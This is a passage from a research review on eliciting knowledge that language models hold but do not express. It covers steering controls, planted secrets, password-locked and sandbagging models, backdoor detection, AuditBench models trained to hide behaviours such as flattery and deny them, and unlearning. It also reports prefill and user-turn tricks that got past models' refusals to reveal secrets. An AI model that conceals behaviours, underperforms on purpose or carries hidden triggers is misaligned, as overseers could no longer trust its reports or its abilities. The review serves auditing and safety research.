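However, a control model that never learned the content might not produce the answer even if the vector contained it. Two models trained from different starting weights may represent France in different directions, so a vector from one could be meaningless in the other. The best control is therefore a copy of the model from just before it learned the content, and the experimenter should check that this copy responds normally to other vectors made in the same way. Such copies are hard to get for facts from the original training data,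 which is one reason researchers often teach models invented facts.

### Checks on the vector

Steering along a random direction of the same length tests whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used this check when they tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They steered along a probe direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect models with backdoors. This worked no better than steering along random directions, so a direction that detects a state need not control it. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone who suspects a backdoor normally doesn't know the trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark study presented in 2026, found that some techniques can flag a tampered model but none reliably reveals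 the backdoor.

Most random directions barely change a model's answers, so an intervention can easily outperform them. A stricter comparison uses a *matched direction*, built in the same way and from the same number of prompts, but for another subject. If a vector made from texts about Japan restores the capital of France as well as one made from texts about France, the effect is not specific to the French trace. The answer may still have been stored, since both vectors could be lifting a general refusal, so the comparison measures how specific an effect is but can't establish whether the answer was stored.

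The intervention is much less likely to have inserted the content if the experimenter built the vector without the target facts. For example, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra recently edited the weights of the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B and made it considerably better at mathematics. According to *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026), the edit amounts to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the small model's current state. Astra had built the direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition, because the small model kept getting stuck in loops. A direction built from such texts is unlikely to contain solutions to mathematics problems, so the small model could probably already do more than it showed.

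A vector made from the original model's state just before it answers can carry the answer into an unlearned copy, even if the prompts leave the answer out, because that state may already contain it. Taking the state from the unlearned copy avoids this problem, since any answer in it that the prompts did not contain must have come from the copy's own weights.

### Checks on the facts and the questions

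A vector built or tuned on some facts may itself contain them, so the experimenter should test it on *held-out facts* that nobody could deduce from the others. If she tunes a vector until the model names the capitals of France and Spain, she should test whether it also helps the model name the capital of Japan. Adding v₁ + v₂ to the linear memory would fail this kind of test, because it would help only with the two countries whose capitals those vectors represent. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied the same principle when they retrained models on some of the removed facts and tested them on the rest.

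The difficulty is ensuring that the held-out facts are independent. Invented people's nationalities are a poor choice if they can be guessed from the names, as happened with the LatentQA reader. Random dates of birth are much better, although a model that never learned them can still guess a plausible year.

*Changing the wording* tests whether the vector has only made certain words more likely. If the vector makes the model answer "Paris" to "What is the capital of France?", the experimenter can ask the question in another language, or ask which river flows through the French capital. She should also ask a question with a different answer, such as what the French national dish is. If the model still says "Paris", the vector is pushing the word regardless of the question. But a vector that carries the idea of Paris could pass all of these tests. Models may also store a fact in a form that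 only certain questions reach, so a real trace could fail some of them.

*Free-text answers* are harder to get right by luck than multiple-choice answers, so correct ones are more convincing. Multiple-choice questions are more sensitive to weak traces because they put the right answer in the prompt, where a model that couldn't produce it can still pick it out. Another reason to use both, given by Harabor and colleagues, is that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

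Experimenters should also check that the model's general ability is unchanged. If steering makes the model worse at everything, a null result may mean only that the model can no longer use its trace. If steering makes it better at everything, its improvement on the forgotten facts may only reflect that general improvement. This check cannot rule out insertion, though, because a vector that contains the answer to one question need not affect the model's answers to others.

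A last check is how the answer changes with the strength of the push. A stronger push does not always bring out more of the same subject before the model breaks down, even though one would expect it to if the direction stands for that subject. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards a third, unrelated task.

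Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so we can't tell from them how often averaged vectors do the same. But they show that success at one strength is weak evidence of what a direction means at another. A smooth rise doesn't prove there is a trace, since an inserted answer also becomes more likely as the intervention gets stronger. The useful comparison is between the model's whole curve and its control's.

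### Borderline cases

Sometimes an answer depends on both the trace and the intervention. When only a tenth of the France pair is left in the linear memory, the network returns 0.1·v₁, which is below the threshold of 0.5. If the experimenter adds 0.45·v₁, the total is 0.55 and the network outputs Paris. With the same addition, a network that never stored the pair reaches only 0.45 and outputs nothing. Comparison with this never-trained control would therefore suggest that the content was revealed, although the experimenter's vector already encoded Paris and supplied 0.45 of the 0.55.

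She can remove this ambiguity by giving every candidate the same push. Adding 0.45 times the sum of all the value vectors leaves Tokyo, Madrid and the rest at 0.45, while Paris again reaches 0.55. The intervention no longer favours any capital, so the choice of Paris must come from the trace. The result still doesn't show whether the model could ever have given the answer by itself, so an experimenter who reports that a fact was "still there" should also report how strong a push it took.

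*Inferred answers* are harder to classify. A model may have lost the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" but still store that the French president lives in Paris and that presidents usually live in capitals. Steering it to reason for longer could then produce the right answer. The information came from the weights, so the intervention didn't insert it, but the trace of the original sentence may be gone. The right control is a model retrained without that sentence, because it could make the same inference.

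Testing for arbitrary details avoids the problem. One of the invented authors in the dataset that Schwarzschild and colleagues used is the daughter of an estate agent and a doctor. After 20 steps of unlearning, the model described her parents as an environmental scientist and an architect. The right professions can't be worked out from general knowledge, so if an intervention restored them for many such authors, but not in a control, it is very unlikely that the model inferred them.

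*Lucky guesses* are still possible with details of this kind, especially when the experimenter asks repeatedly. If a model has a 1% chance of guessing an answer on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of giving that answer at least once in 100 attempts. The experimenter should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and count wrong answers as well as right ones. It also helps to score the same replies against a shuffled answer key, in which each author has another author's parents. If the replies match both keys about equally often, the model has only learned which professions are common.

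## Do models hold knowledge that ordinary questions do not bring out?

No one has tried to hide facts in most language models, so any knowledge they fail to express is hidden unintentionally. How much of this hidden knowledge they have depends on what counts as knowing a fact. Models know fairly little if one wrong answer is enough to rule knowledge out, but a great deal if a slight preference for the right answer counts.

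### Ranking the right answer first

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as ranking right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they form every pair of a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A random score would give about one half. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the model ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

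The scores can come from the model's output or from its internal activations. One output score is the probability that the model generates the answer, and another is the probability that it calls the answer correct when asked to check it. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations after it has read the question and the answer. If the probe ranks answers better than any output score does, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

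For example, they asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Pairing each of two correct answers with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model was by far most likely to generate "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58, and its generation probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in only three pairs. Asking the model to check each answer ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

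The full study tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one by hand if it had not appeared. K was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best output score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Such knowledge is hard to use, because choosing among sampled answers can't help if the right one is never sampled. Picking the answer the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have reached 32.0%.

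The probe was tested on held-out facts, since the researchers removed overlaps between its training questions and the test questions. It also can't have succeeded just by favouring answers the model was likely to give, because that would have put the never-sampled answers last. But the researchers used one wording per question and did not try to optimise the prompt, so a better prompt might have brought out the knowledge that theirs did not.

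### A right answer among the likely tokens

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, look for missing answers in the model's list of likely next tokens. A model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington State may still rank "Olympia" highly. Their measure is

Hits@k = (questions with the correct answer among the k most likely tokens) / (all questions)

Llama-3-8B correctly answered about 10% of questions about popular entries in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. The correct answer was among the model's top 5 candidates for 48.3% of questions (Hits@5) and among its top 100 for 90.5% (Hits@100), which looks like a large store of unexpressed facts.

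However, a token counts as a hit if it shares just three consecutive characters with the answer, so "Utopia" would count as a hit for "Olympia". Tao and colleagues don't report how often matches would occur by chance, which makes the scores hard to interpret. If each token independently had a 1% chance of matching by accident, 100 tokens would include at least one match about 63% of the time, and five tokens about 5% of the time.

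The real rate of accidental matches could be higher, because the likely tokens after a question about a person are mostly pieces of names. The Hits@5 result is more believable, because accidental matches alone would produce 48% only if about one token in eight matched.

Some of the results at k = 100 look like chance matches. The small model Qwen2-1.5B scored over 70% on DBpedia while answering about 1% of the questions correctly. On questions about books, Llama-3-8B scored 67.8% and the much larger Llama-3-70B only 44.2%. Differences in how often the models' tokens match by chance seem a more likely explanation for these departures from the accuracy ranking than the one Tao and colleagues give, that Hits@k measures something real inside the model. Scoring the models against a shuffled answer key would measure how often chance matches occur.

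In a second experiment, the whole answer had to be right. The prompt told the models to say "unsure" if they didn't know. Tao and colleagues blocked "unsure" and other uninformative tokens, took the most likely remaining token, and let the model continue from there. Accuracy on popular DBpedia entries rose from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama-3-70B, but only from 16.5% to 16.7% for Mistral-7B. The list of blocked tokens contains nothing about the answers, so it can't have supplied them, although some of the extra correct answers may be lucky guesses. A prompt that didn't offer "unsure" might have raised accuracy as much.

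### When a better prompt is enough

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) measured how much hidden knowledge can be reached only through a model's internals. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model's answer was always yes. A probe trained on other logical structures gave a valid conclusion a higher score than an invalid one 96% of the time, where chance is 50%.

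Most of that information had already reached the output. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked conclusions correctly 89% of the time, but "yes" always scored higher. Shifting the threshold for "yes" by an amount chosen on other structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%. The shift is a single number and can't contain 1,200 answers, so the model had already computed most of them, and an ordinary prompt could bring them out.

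A misplaced dividing line cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to all their scores leaves the ranking unchanged. A more relevant result from Villuri and colleagues is that when models wrote the conclusions themselves, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. *Inside-Out* compares its probe with output scores, so it does not show how well a classifier could do from the text alone, for example by guessing that "Volvo Buses" makes a Volvo.

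*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests for stored facts without access to a model's internals. The researchers gave each model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact, typically about 100 words, and counted the fact as encoded if the model usually supplied it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts, but could not directly recall 26% to 34%. The standard for recall was strict, requiring a model to answer four questions, two in each direction. Models built to reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had missed, but only 5% to 20% of those they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly retrieves stored facts. The paper argues that much apparently hidden knowledge needs only the right prompt or context.

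In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of whether inserted text supplies the answers. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra computation itself must have contributed. Because the filler contains no information about the questions, the added facts can only have come from the weights.

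Meaningless filler never helped as much as real reasoning. In another test, the researchers listed the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and supplied the list with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit over repeated attempts. The list is a richer cue than filler but a less clean one, because it could still contain an answer mentioned in passing. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adds that reasoning models don't recall knowledge as well as they can by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve their recall.

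### What later training hides

*LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of hidden knowledge rarely check what a model saw in training. Experiments with invented people avoid this problem. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on 100,000 invented biographies and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

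Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on half of the people from its original training and tested it on the other half. When they did this 150 steps into the new training, the model recovered nearly all the answers, and at the end of the new training it recovered 96%. The retraining could not have supplied these answers, because one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. The researchers call this kind of loss *spurious forgetting*, because the model had kept the facts but lost the ability to apply them to the task.

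Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how new facts can hide old ones. In their simplified memory, all keys share a component μ:

k_i = √α·μ + √(1 − α)·e_i

Here e_i is specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The specific parts are nearly at right angles, so the dot product of any two keys is about α. A weight change that moves the internal state for a new fact therefore moves the state for every old fact too, by about α times as much. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, these pushes add up, and every old state h_a drifts in the same direction:

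rate of change of h_a ≈ −α · (average error signal of the new facts)

The drift raises the scores of the new answers above those of the old ones. But it changes the old facts' states by the same amount, so for most of those facts the right answer still scores highest among the old answers.

Palit and colleagues tested the idea on OLMo 2 1B, a model trained on real text, by training it on facts about invented people. Its recall of previously learned facts collapsed, partly recovered as this training continued, and then slowly declined. When they trained it on facts about real products instead, recall never recovered. In both cases, removing the largest single direction from each weight update restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

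Deleting France from the linear memory changed the weights along a single direction, so reversing part of an update could in principle restore a deleted fact. But a rank-one matrix returns a multiple of the same vector for every input, so it can't hold separate answers to many unrelated questions. Most of the restored facts must have survived in the rest of the weights. The slow decline that remained after the edit looks like real loss.

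This edit requires a copy of the model from before the new training. Palit and colleagues note that earlier researchers restored some lost abilities by changing only the prompt.

Skills can become inaccessible in a similar way. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*. A *function vector* represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. To build one, they show the model worked examples and record the average output of each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention). They then patch each average into runs with wrong answers in the examples, and add together the ten averages that best restore the right output.

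They conclude that later training mainly changes which function an input activates and leaves the functions in place. In one run, Llama-2-7B-chat's score on counting objects fell to 67% of its original value, then rose to 122% after training on two more tasks. The recovery fits their account, although the later tasks might have retaught the skill. Forgetting was reduced when they kept function vectors stable during training and pulled the model's ordinary outputs towards those it gives when the vector is added.

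Like the "opposite of" vectors described earlier, a function vector mainly specifies which task to perform, so if it restores performance, the ability to do the task was still in the weights. Worked examples in the prompt, which might also indicate the task, were not enough to restore performance here. Before Llama-3-8B was trained on a series of text-generation tasks, its average score on four general tests was 51 without examples and 56 with five. After that training, it was about 40 in both cases.

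### Steering a base model to reason

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers, or by *distillation*, which trains it to imitate another model's reasoning. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the reasoning model's advantage they could recover by steering the base model.

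They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences of the reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 types of step, such as checking a result. For each type, they trained a vector that made the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token. Both models then processed each new problem together, and any next token they agreed on was kept. When the models disagreed, the reasoning model's internal state determined the type of step, and the matching vector was added to the base model, which then wrote the token.

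The share of the gap recovered is the steered model's gain over the base model, divided by the reasoning model's gain. These are some of the results on MATH500, a set of competition problems:

| Base model | How the reasoning model was trained | Base accuracy | Steered accuracy | Reasoning model's accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 82.7% |
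| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled models. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, steering affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new steps.

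There are two reasons to think the vectors do not insert new knowledge into the base model. A handful of vectors trained on other problems cannot contain the answers to new ones, and random vectors of the same length made the base model worse. But the intervention is more than the vectors, since the reasoning model is also used to choose when to steer and which vector to use.

The results depend heavily on that schedule. In the 1.5B and 32B pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets. Steering at random positions reduced the recovery to −8% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one, and choosing the type of step at random reduced it to between 20% and 28%.

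Counting the bits doesn't support Venhoff and colleagues' argument that so few interventions carry too little information to produce correct answers. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens and the method steers 30 of them. Choosing the 30 positions can carry about 160 bits, and choosing one of 15 types at each position can carry another 30 × log₂ 15 ≈ 117 bits. A three-digit answer takes only about 10 bits.

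This is an upper limit, and the base model is unlikely to decode an answer from the timing. But the schedule can still supply the ability to notice mistakes without giving away the answer. When the base model is about to write a wrong number, the reasoning model's prediction will often differ, so the steering is applied exactly where the mistake would have been.

The distilled models are some evidence that a good schedule isn't enough to make steering work. They solve at least as many problems as the models trained by reinforcement learning and set the schedule in the same way, yet steering the base model recovered little of their advantage over it. However, their vectors fitted the base model less well, so steering may have failed even with a good schedule. A cleaner experiment would take the schedule from the base model's own activations or from a fixed rule. Mack and Turner's single vector,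 which made a small model write out its arithmetic, needed no schedule.

A better prompt might also have closed part of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues gave the base model the same prompt with and without steering. This isolates the effect of steering but doesn't show how well the base model could do with worked examples or an instruction to check each step.

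## Can internal methods recover a secret that was planted on purpose?

Researchers can disagree about whether a model knew the right answer when a probe ranks that answer first but the model gives a wrong one. They can settle such questions by training a model to hold a particular fact or ability that it does not normally express. Researchers call such a model a *model organism*, a term from biology. Because they know what they planted, they can check whether each recovery is correct and identify false positives. They also usually have a copy of the model from before the secret was planted, which they can use as a control.

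### A word the model never says

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without saying it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play it, each with its own secret word. Another model wrote the training conversations, in which the assistant gives hints and the user asks for more or guesses wrong. The secret word never appeared in these conversations, so each copy had to infer it from the hints.

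The model never revealed the secret word in response to plain requests, and it did so in 2.4% of attempts with more cunning ones. Starting its reply with "My secret word is" drew out the word 2% of the time at first, but 57.5% of the time after three rounds of the game. A second language model that was shown the hints and asked to guess the word was right 54.5% of the time.

To test the internal methods, the team read the model's activations while it gave hints. They applied the logit lens at layer 32, averaged each token's probability over the reply, and excluded any token the model had written. The top remaining token was the secret word in 16.5% of replies, and the word was among the top five in 35%. Sparse autoencoder features did about as well. The hints revealed the word more often than the activations did.

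### Three secrets and two kinds of question

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, October 2025) followed this with a broader test, which included new Taboo models for "gold", "moon" and "flag". Two other models learned their user's gender from 500 questions, such as how much iron the user should eat, with answers that suited only women or only men. They also learned to deny knowing the gender. A last model received an instruction such as "reply in the Polish language" in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and had to obey it without revealing it. The word and the gender are stored in the weights, but this instruction is in the prompt, so the last setting tests whether a method can find content that is active but unspoken.

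Before looking for the secrets, the team checked that the models had learned them. On tasks that required the secret, the trained models did about as well as models that hadn't been trained on it but were given it in the prompt.

A smaller language model then acted as auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for, was given one conversation and the output of one method, and guessed the secret. Standard questions asked for a hint or everyday advice, while direct questions pressed the model with the secret to reveal it. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for the word and the gender; random guesses of the gender would be right half the time. For the coded instruction, the table gives a similarity score for the best of five guesses.

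| What the auditor saw besides the conversation | Word, standard | Word, direct | Instruction, standard | Instruction, direct | Gender, standard | Gender, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.1 | 1.1 | 23.7 | 13.4 | 51.8 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens tokens | 84.0 | 4.1 | 18.5 | 21.4 | 68.2 | 66.2 |
| Tokens whose input vectors resemble the activations | 85.1 | 2.8 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
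| Descriptions of active SAE features | 62.4 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 26.3 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
| A reply written with noise in the activations | – | 1.4 | – | 16.8 | – | 57.1 |
| A reply that starts "My secret is" or similar | – | 4.3 | – | 95.9 | – | 95.5 |
| The model's continuation of the *user's* next message | – | 7.2 | – | 96.8 | – | 97.7 |

The methods in the last two rows use only the model's output, and they recovered the instruction and the gender better than every method that used the model's internals. Having the model continue the user's message may work because it was trained to keep the secret only in the assistant's turns.

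As a control, the team read the original model's activations in the same way. The auditor identified the Taboo word 19.4% of the time using logit lens tokens from the original model, compared with 84.0% using tokens from the trained models. The original model's tokens were worse than no tokens at all. The information that helped the auditor must therefore have come from the training.

The best internal method depended on the secret. Feature descriptions were much better than tokens at recovering the gender but worse at recovering the word, so an investigator who doesn't know what kind of secret to look for would not know which method to trust. With only three words and two genders, it is hard to tell how much the results would vary from one secret to another.

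### Refusing without remembering

On direct questions, the logit lens gave the auditor the Taboo word only 4.1% of the time. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without retrieving its secret word. A refusal reads the same whether the word is "gold" or "moon", so the lens has little to detect in most replies, whereas the model has to retrieve the word to give a hint.

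This case corresponds to the "stored, not cued" row of the linear memory, so an investigator who wants to read the secret should ask a question the model can answer well only by using the secret.

The explanation fits the word much better than the gender, which was about as readable during direct questions as during standard ones. A question about the user's gender may itself activate the stored gender, whereas "What is the word?" has no particular connection to gold. Cywiński and colleagues did not test this.

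It can't be the whole explanation for the word either. A reply that starts "My secret is" requires the word, yet rarely produced it. The team attributes this to training that strongly suppressed the English word, since asking for it in another language worked notably better. The Taboo models therefore seem to combine something like an input gate, because a refusal never retrieves the word, with something like an output filter. Asking for a hint gets past the gate, and reading the activations bypasses the filter.

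A better method of reading activations can also recover the secret word from more refusals. Karvonen and colleagues recorded activations while Taboo models responded to "What is the word?" and passed them to an Activation Oracle. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. The comparison is inexact because Karvonen and colleagues describe 20 Taboo models, while the 4% is an average over three. The oracle may also have guessed some of the words by chance. But if most of the difference is real, the word was active in some refusals and the logit lens failed to detect it.

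Adding random noise to the activations is the form of forced activation least likely to insert the answer, since noise contains no information about the secret. It barely helped the auditor, whose success rose from 1.1% to 1.4% for the word and from 50.5% to 57.1% for the gender. Making the model choose its words more randomly did slightly better. Cywiński and colleagues attribute most of these small gains to less coherent replies that revealed clues, such as gendered emojis.

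### Steering a model to confess

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that Cywiński and colleagues did not try, steering models towards honesty. Its models had hidden behaviours instead of hidden facts. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained them not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour.

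With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. When it could also steer the model along a direction built from honest and dishonest replies, it succeeded in 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. In an ordinary model, nobody could have been sure that these confessions were false. Steering can evidently make a model confess to something of which it holds no trace, so a confession under steering needs independent support.

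A vector built from reply openings that had drawn out confessions did better, beating conversation alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The most successful tool, at 58.0%, used a helper model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, and the agent looked through the results. This tool did not involve the suspect model's activations.

### Abilities locked behind a password

A planted secret can also be a skill, as in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), which studied models that show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often unlocked an ability, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the subject. Rewarding the model for good answers also often worked, but less reliably.

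Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025. Besides a password-locked model, they built a *circuit-broken* one, with additional training that changes both its internal states and its words when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability of both models, but steering did not. On a programming task, only further training worked on the circuit-broken model.

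*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) later tested both designs in two versions of the model Mistral. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions asked without the password. Guessing among four options would give about 25%.

| Method | Locked, base version | Locked, chat version | Circuit-broken, base version | Circuit-broken, chat version |
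|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's reply for it | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Further training of all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Trained adjustment of selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

The circuit-broken chat model was the most resistant. Prompting left it close to guessing, and the most effective method reached only 39.2%. The circuit-broken base model resisted worked examples but not having its reply started for it, so an investigator who tried only worked examples could easily conclude that the ability was missing. Further training did worse than prompting on the locked models, contrary to the earlier findings. Niyigaba and colleagues used very few demonstrations (four in their main experiments),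 and the results varied widely between runs.

Their own method identifies attention heads whose activity becomes less coordinated with that of related heads when a model underperforms. They first tried it on models that had no lock and were only told to answer badly. Switching off the selected heads at the last token of the prompt raised Mistral-24B's accuracy on 13,228 test questions by 12 to 18 percentage points, depending on how they measured coordination. Switching off random heads in the same layers lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. They had chosen the heads using other questions, and switching a head off supplies no answers, so the extra correct answers must have come from the weights.

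Switching off heads helped much less when training had put the block into the weights. It added at most 1.4 points when combined with either kind of prompting. The better results in the table required training a small adjustment to each selected head.

### Answers withheld without a planted lock

A model sometimes withholds what it knows even though nobody built it to do so. In the Anthropic study used earlier to count bits, Claude 3.5 Haiku did no better than guessing on two-option questions after a statement of harmful intent. Turning down one refusal feature restored most of the right answers.

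The researchers also looked for where the block acts. In about 93% of cases, a feature that normally marks the correct option was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. But the attention heads that usually carry the chosen option forward no longer picked it out reliably. The block therefore acted after the model had distinguished the right answer from the wrong one, but before it produced its output.

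The base model answered every question correctly even when the prompt included the statement of harmful intent, so later training must have created the block, or at least extended an existing one to such questions. The researchers present these findings as preliminary. The task is also easy because the prompt always contains the right answer, so the results don't show that the same intervention would help a model recall a fact missing from the prompt.

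### Are planted secrets too easy to find?

Methods that find planted secrets may work partly because of how the secrets were planted. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms, including Taboo models. They ran each fine-tuned model and the original model on unrelated web text, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text that resembled its fine-tuning data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, one model trained on false facts about baking wrote something like a cake recipe.

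An AI agent given these results identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with them. The steering had revealed content stored in the trained models' weights. This content was so easy to reveal because every training example concerned the same subject, and the models had learned to keep that subject active all the time. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no such trace.

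Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem. In a first draft, they trained the Taboo and gender models without unrelated conversations, which they later wrote made internal methods "unrealistically effective" on the Taboo model. For the results above, they mixed in ten times as much ordinary chat. Minder and colleagues found that even one unrelated text for every ten training examples greatly reduced the bias, though some models then learned the planted facts less well. Comparing a model with its original can also reveal a secret without access to activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) compared the output scores of a Taboo model before and after it was trained on the secret word "smile", and found that words such as "selfies" and "photographers" had become more likely.

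The way a secret is planted also affects which methods work. In the AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, internal tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. In models whose training not to confess also penalised examples of confessions, the agent did slightly worse with the same tools than with conversation alone. A method that works on one kind of model organism may therefore fail on another.

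Censored models offer a more natural comparison. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but the models sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they contain information they usually don't reveal. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on such subjects and checked the replies against more than 1,500 facts. Getting the model to continue the user's message, which had worked best on the planted secrets, made the replies less accurate than they were with no intervention. Sparse autoencoders gave little useful information.

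Further training on honest replies about unrelated subjects was more effective. In one model, it raised the share of facts recovered over ten replies from 26% to 73%. The model can't have learned these facts from the training examples, which contained none of them. Lucky guesses are harder to rule out, because there is no copy of the model that never read about the Tiananmen protests to compare it with. For instance, a model could guess that people remember the victims with candles, but it is unlikely to guess that they use the image of "Tank Man".

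Much of the censored knowledge was not deeply hidden. Dropping the chat format or filling the prompt with earlier question-and-answer pairs also brought out many more facts. When a censored model was asked to judge its own reply as if another model had written it, it spotted falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model.

Even these models are only a partial guide to what a model might conceal without being deliberately trained to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) says that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they developed during training. Cywiński and colleagues planted each secret in a single round of training, and they note that secrets that arise more naturally may be spread more widely through the network and be harder to read.

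## How do unlearning methods stop a model from answering?

Researchers who plant a secret train a model to keep it. Developers who want a model to unlearn something start with one that answers freely and train it until it stops. Most of their methods minimise a loss of the form

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ·L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights. The first term, calculated on the forget set, shrinks as the model gets worse at that material. The second, calculated on other data, grows if the model's general ability suffers, and the number λ sets how much that counts. With a small λ the model may lose abilities it should keep, and with a large one it may go on answering.

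Neither term of the loss compares the model with one retrained without the forget set, which is the standard that defines unlearning. Blocking a trace can therefore lower the loss just as well as deleting it.

### Pushing the answer's probability down

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the model gives the next token in its data a higher probability. Gradient ascent makes the opposite adjustment on the forget set, which amounts to minimising

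L_forget = average of log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. This logarithm has no lower limit. It is −0.1 when the probability is 0.9, −4.6 when it is 0.01 and −13.8 when it is one in a million. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and the growing changes eventually ruin its other abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic collapse. A variant called GradDiff adds ordinary training on retained data, but Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, describe the balance between the two opposing terms as fragile.

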